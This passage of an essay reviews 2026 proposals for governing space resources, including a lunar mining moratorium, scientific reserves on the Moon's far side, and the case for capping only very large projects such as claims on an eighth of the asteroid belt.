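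Enforcers would also need to know what to forbid. The supplement would ban torture and slavery, but a commenter on *AI 2040* notes that it leaves their exact definitions to future AI. Another commenter, in a forum thread on *AI 2040*, thought the plan was too strange to persuade policymakers.

Proposals about the Moon are more likely to affect choices made today. *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports a call for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon, because mining too quickly could do irreversible damage. *Should Scientists Have Research "Reserves" on the Moon?* (Petersen, 2026) discusses keeping some places for science, such as the far side, which is shielded from the Earth's radio noise. The philosopher Camille Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, leans towards rules like those for deep-sea mining, which control who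 may mine and who benefits. Wood (2026), in *Two commons, one pattern*, sees the oceans as a warning. In 1883 the biologist Thomas Huxley wrongly assured an audience that the great sea fisheries could not run out.

Others think waiting would be a mistake. Wood-Osterwald (2026), in *The surprising case for space mining*, expects that space mining could begin within five to ten years and reduce the damage industry does on Earth. Foust (2026), in *Lunacy*, reviews a book of the same name by the philosopher Ben Bramble, who would allow only scientific activity in space for now. Foust says this is as unrealistic as a city of a million people on Mars within 25 years, and notes that it would probably rule out communications and navigation satellites.

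That is a fair objection to a general ban, but a weak one to a limit that applies only to very large projects. An eighth of the asteroid belt is about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly three million times the mass of material the world now extracts in a year. No company planning a mine today would come near that, so governments could agree on the limit now at almost no cost to anyone.
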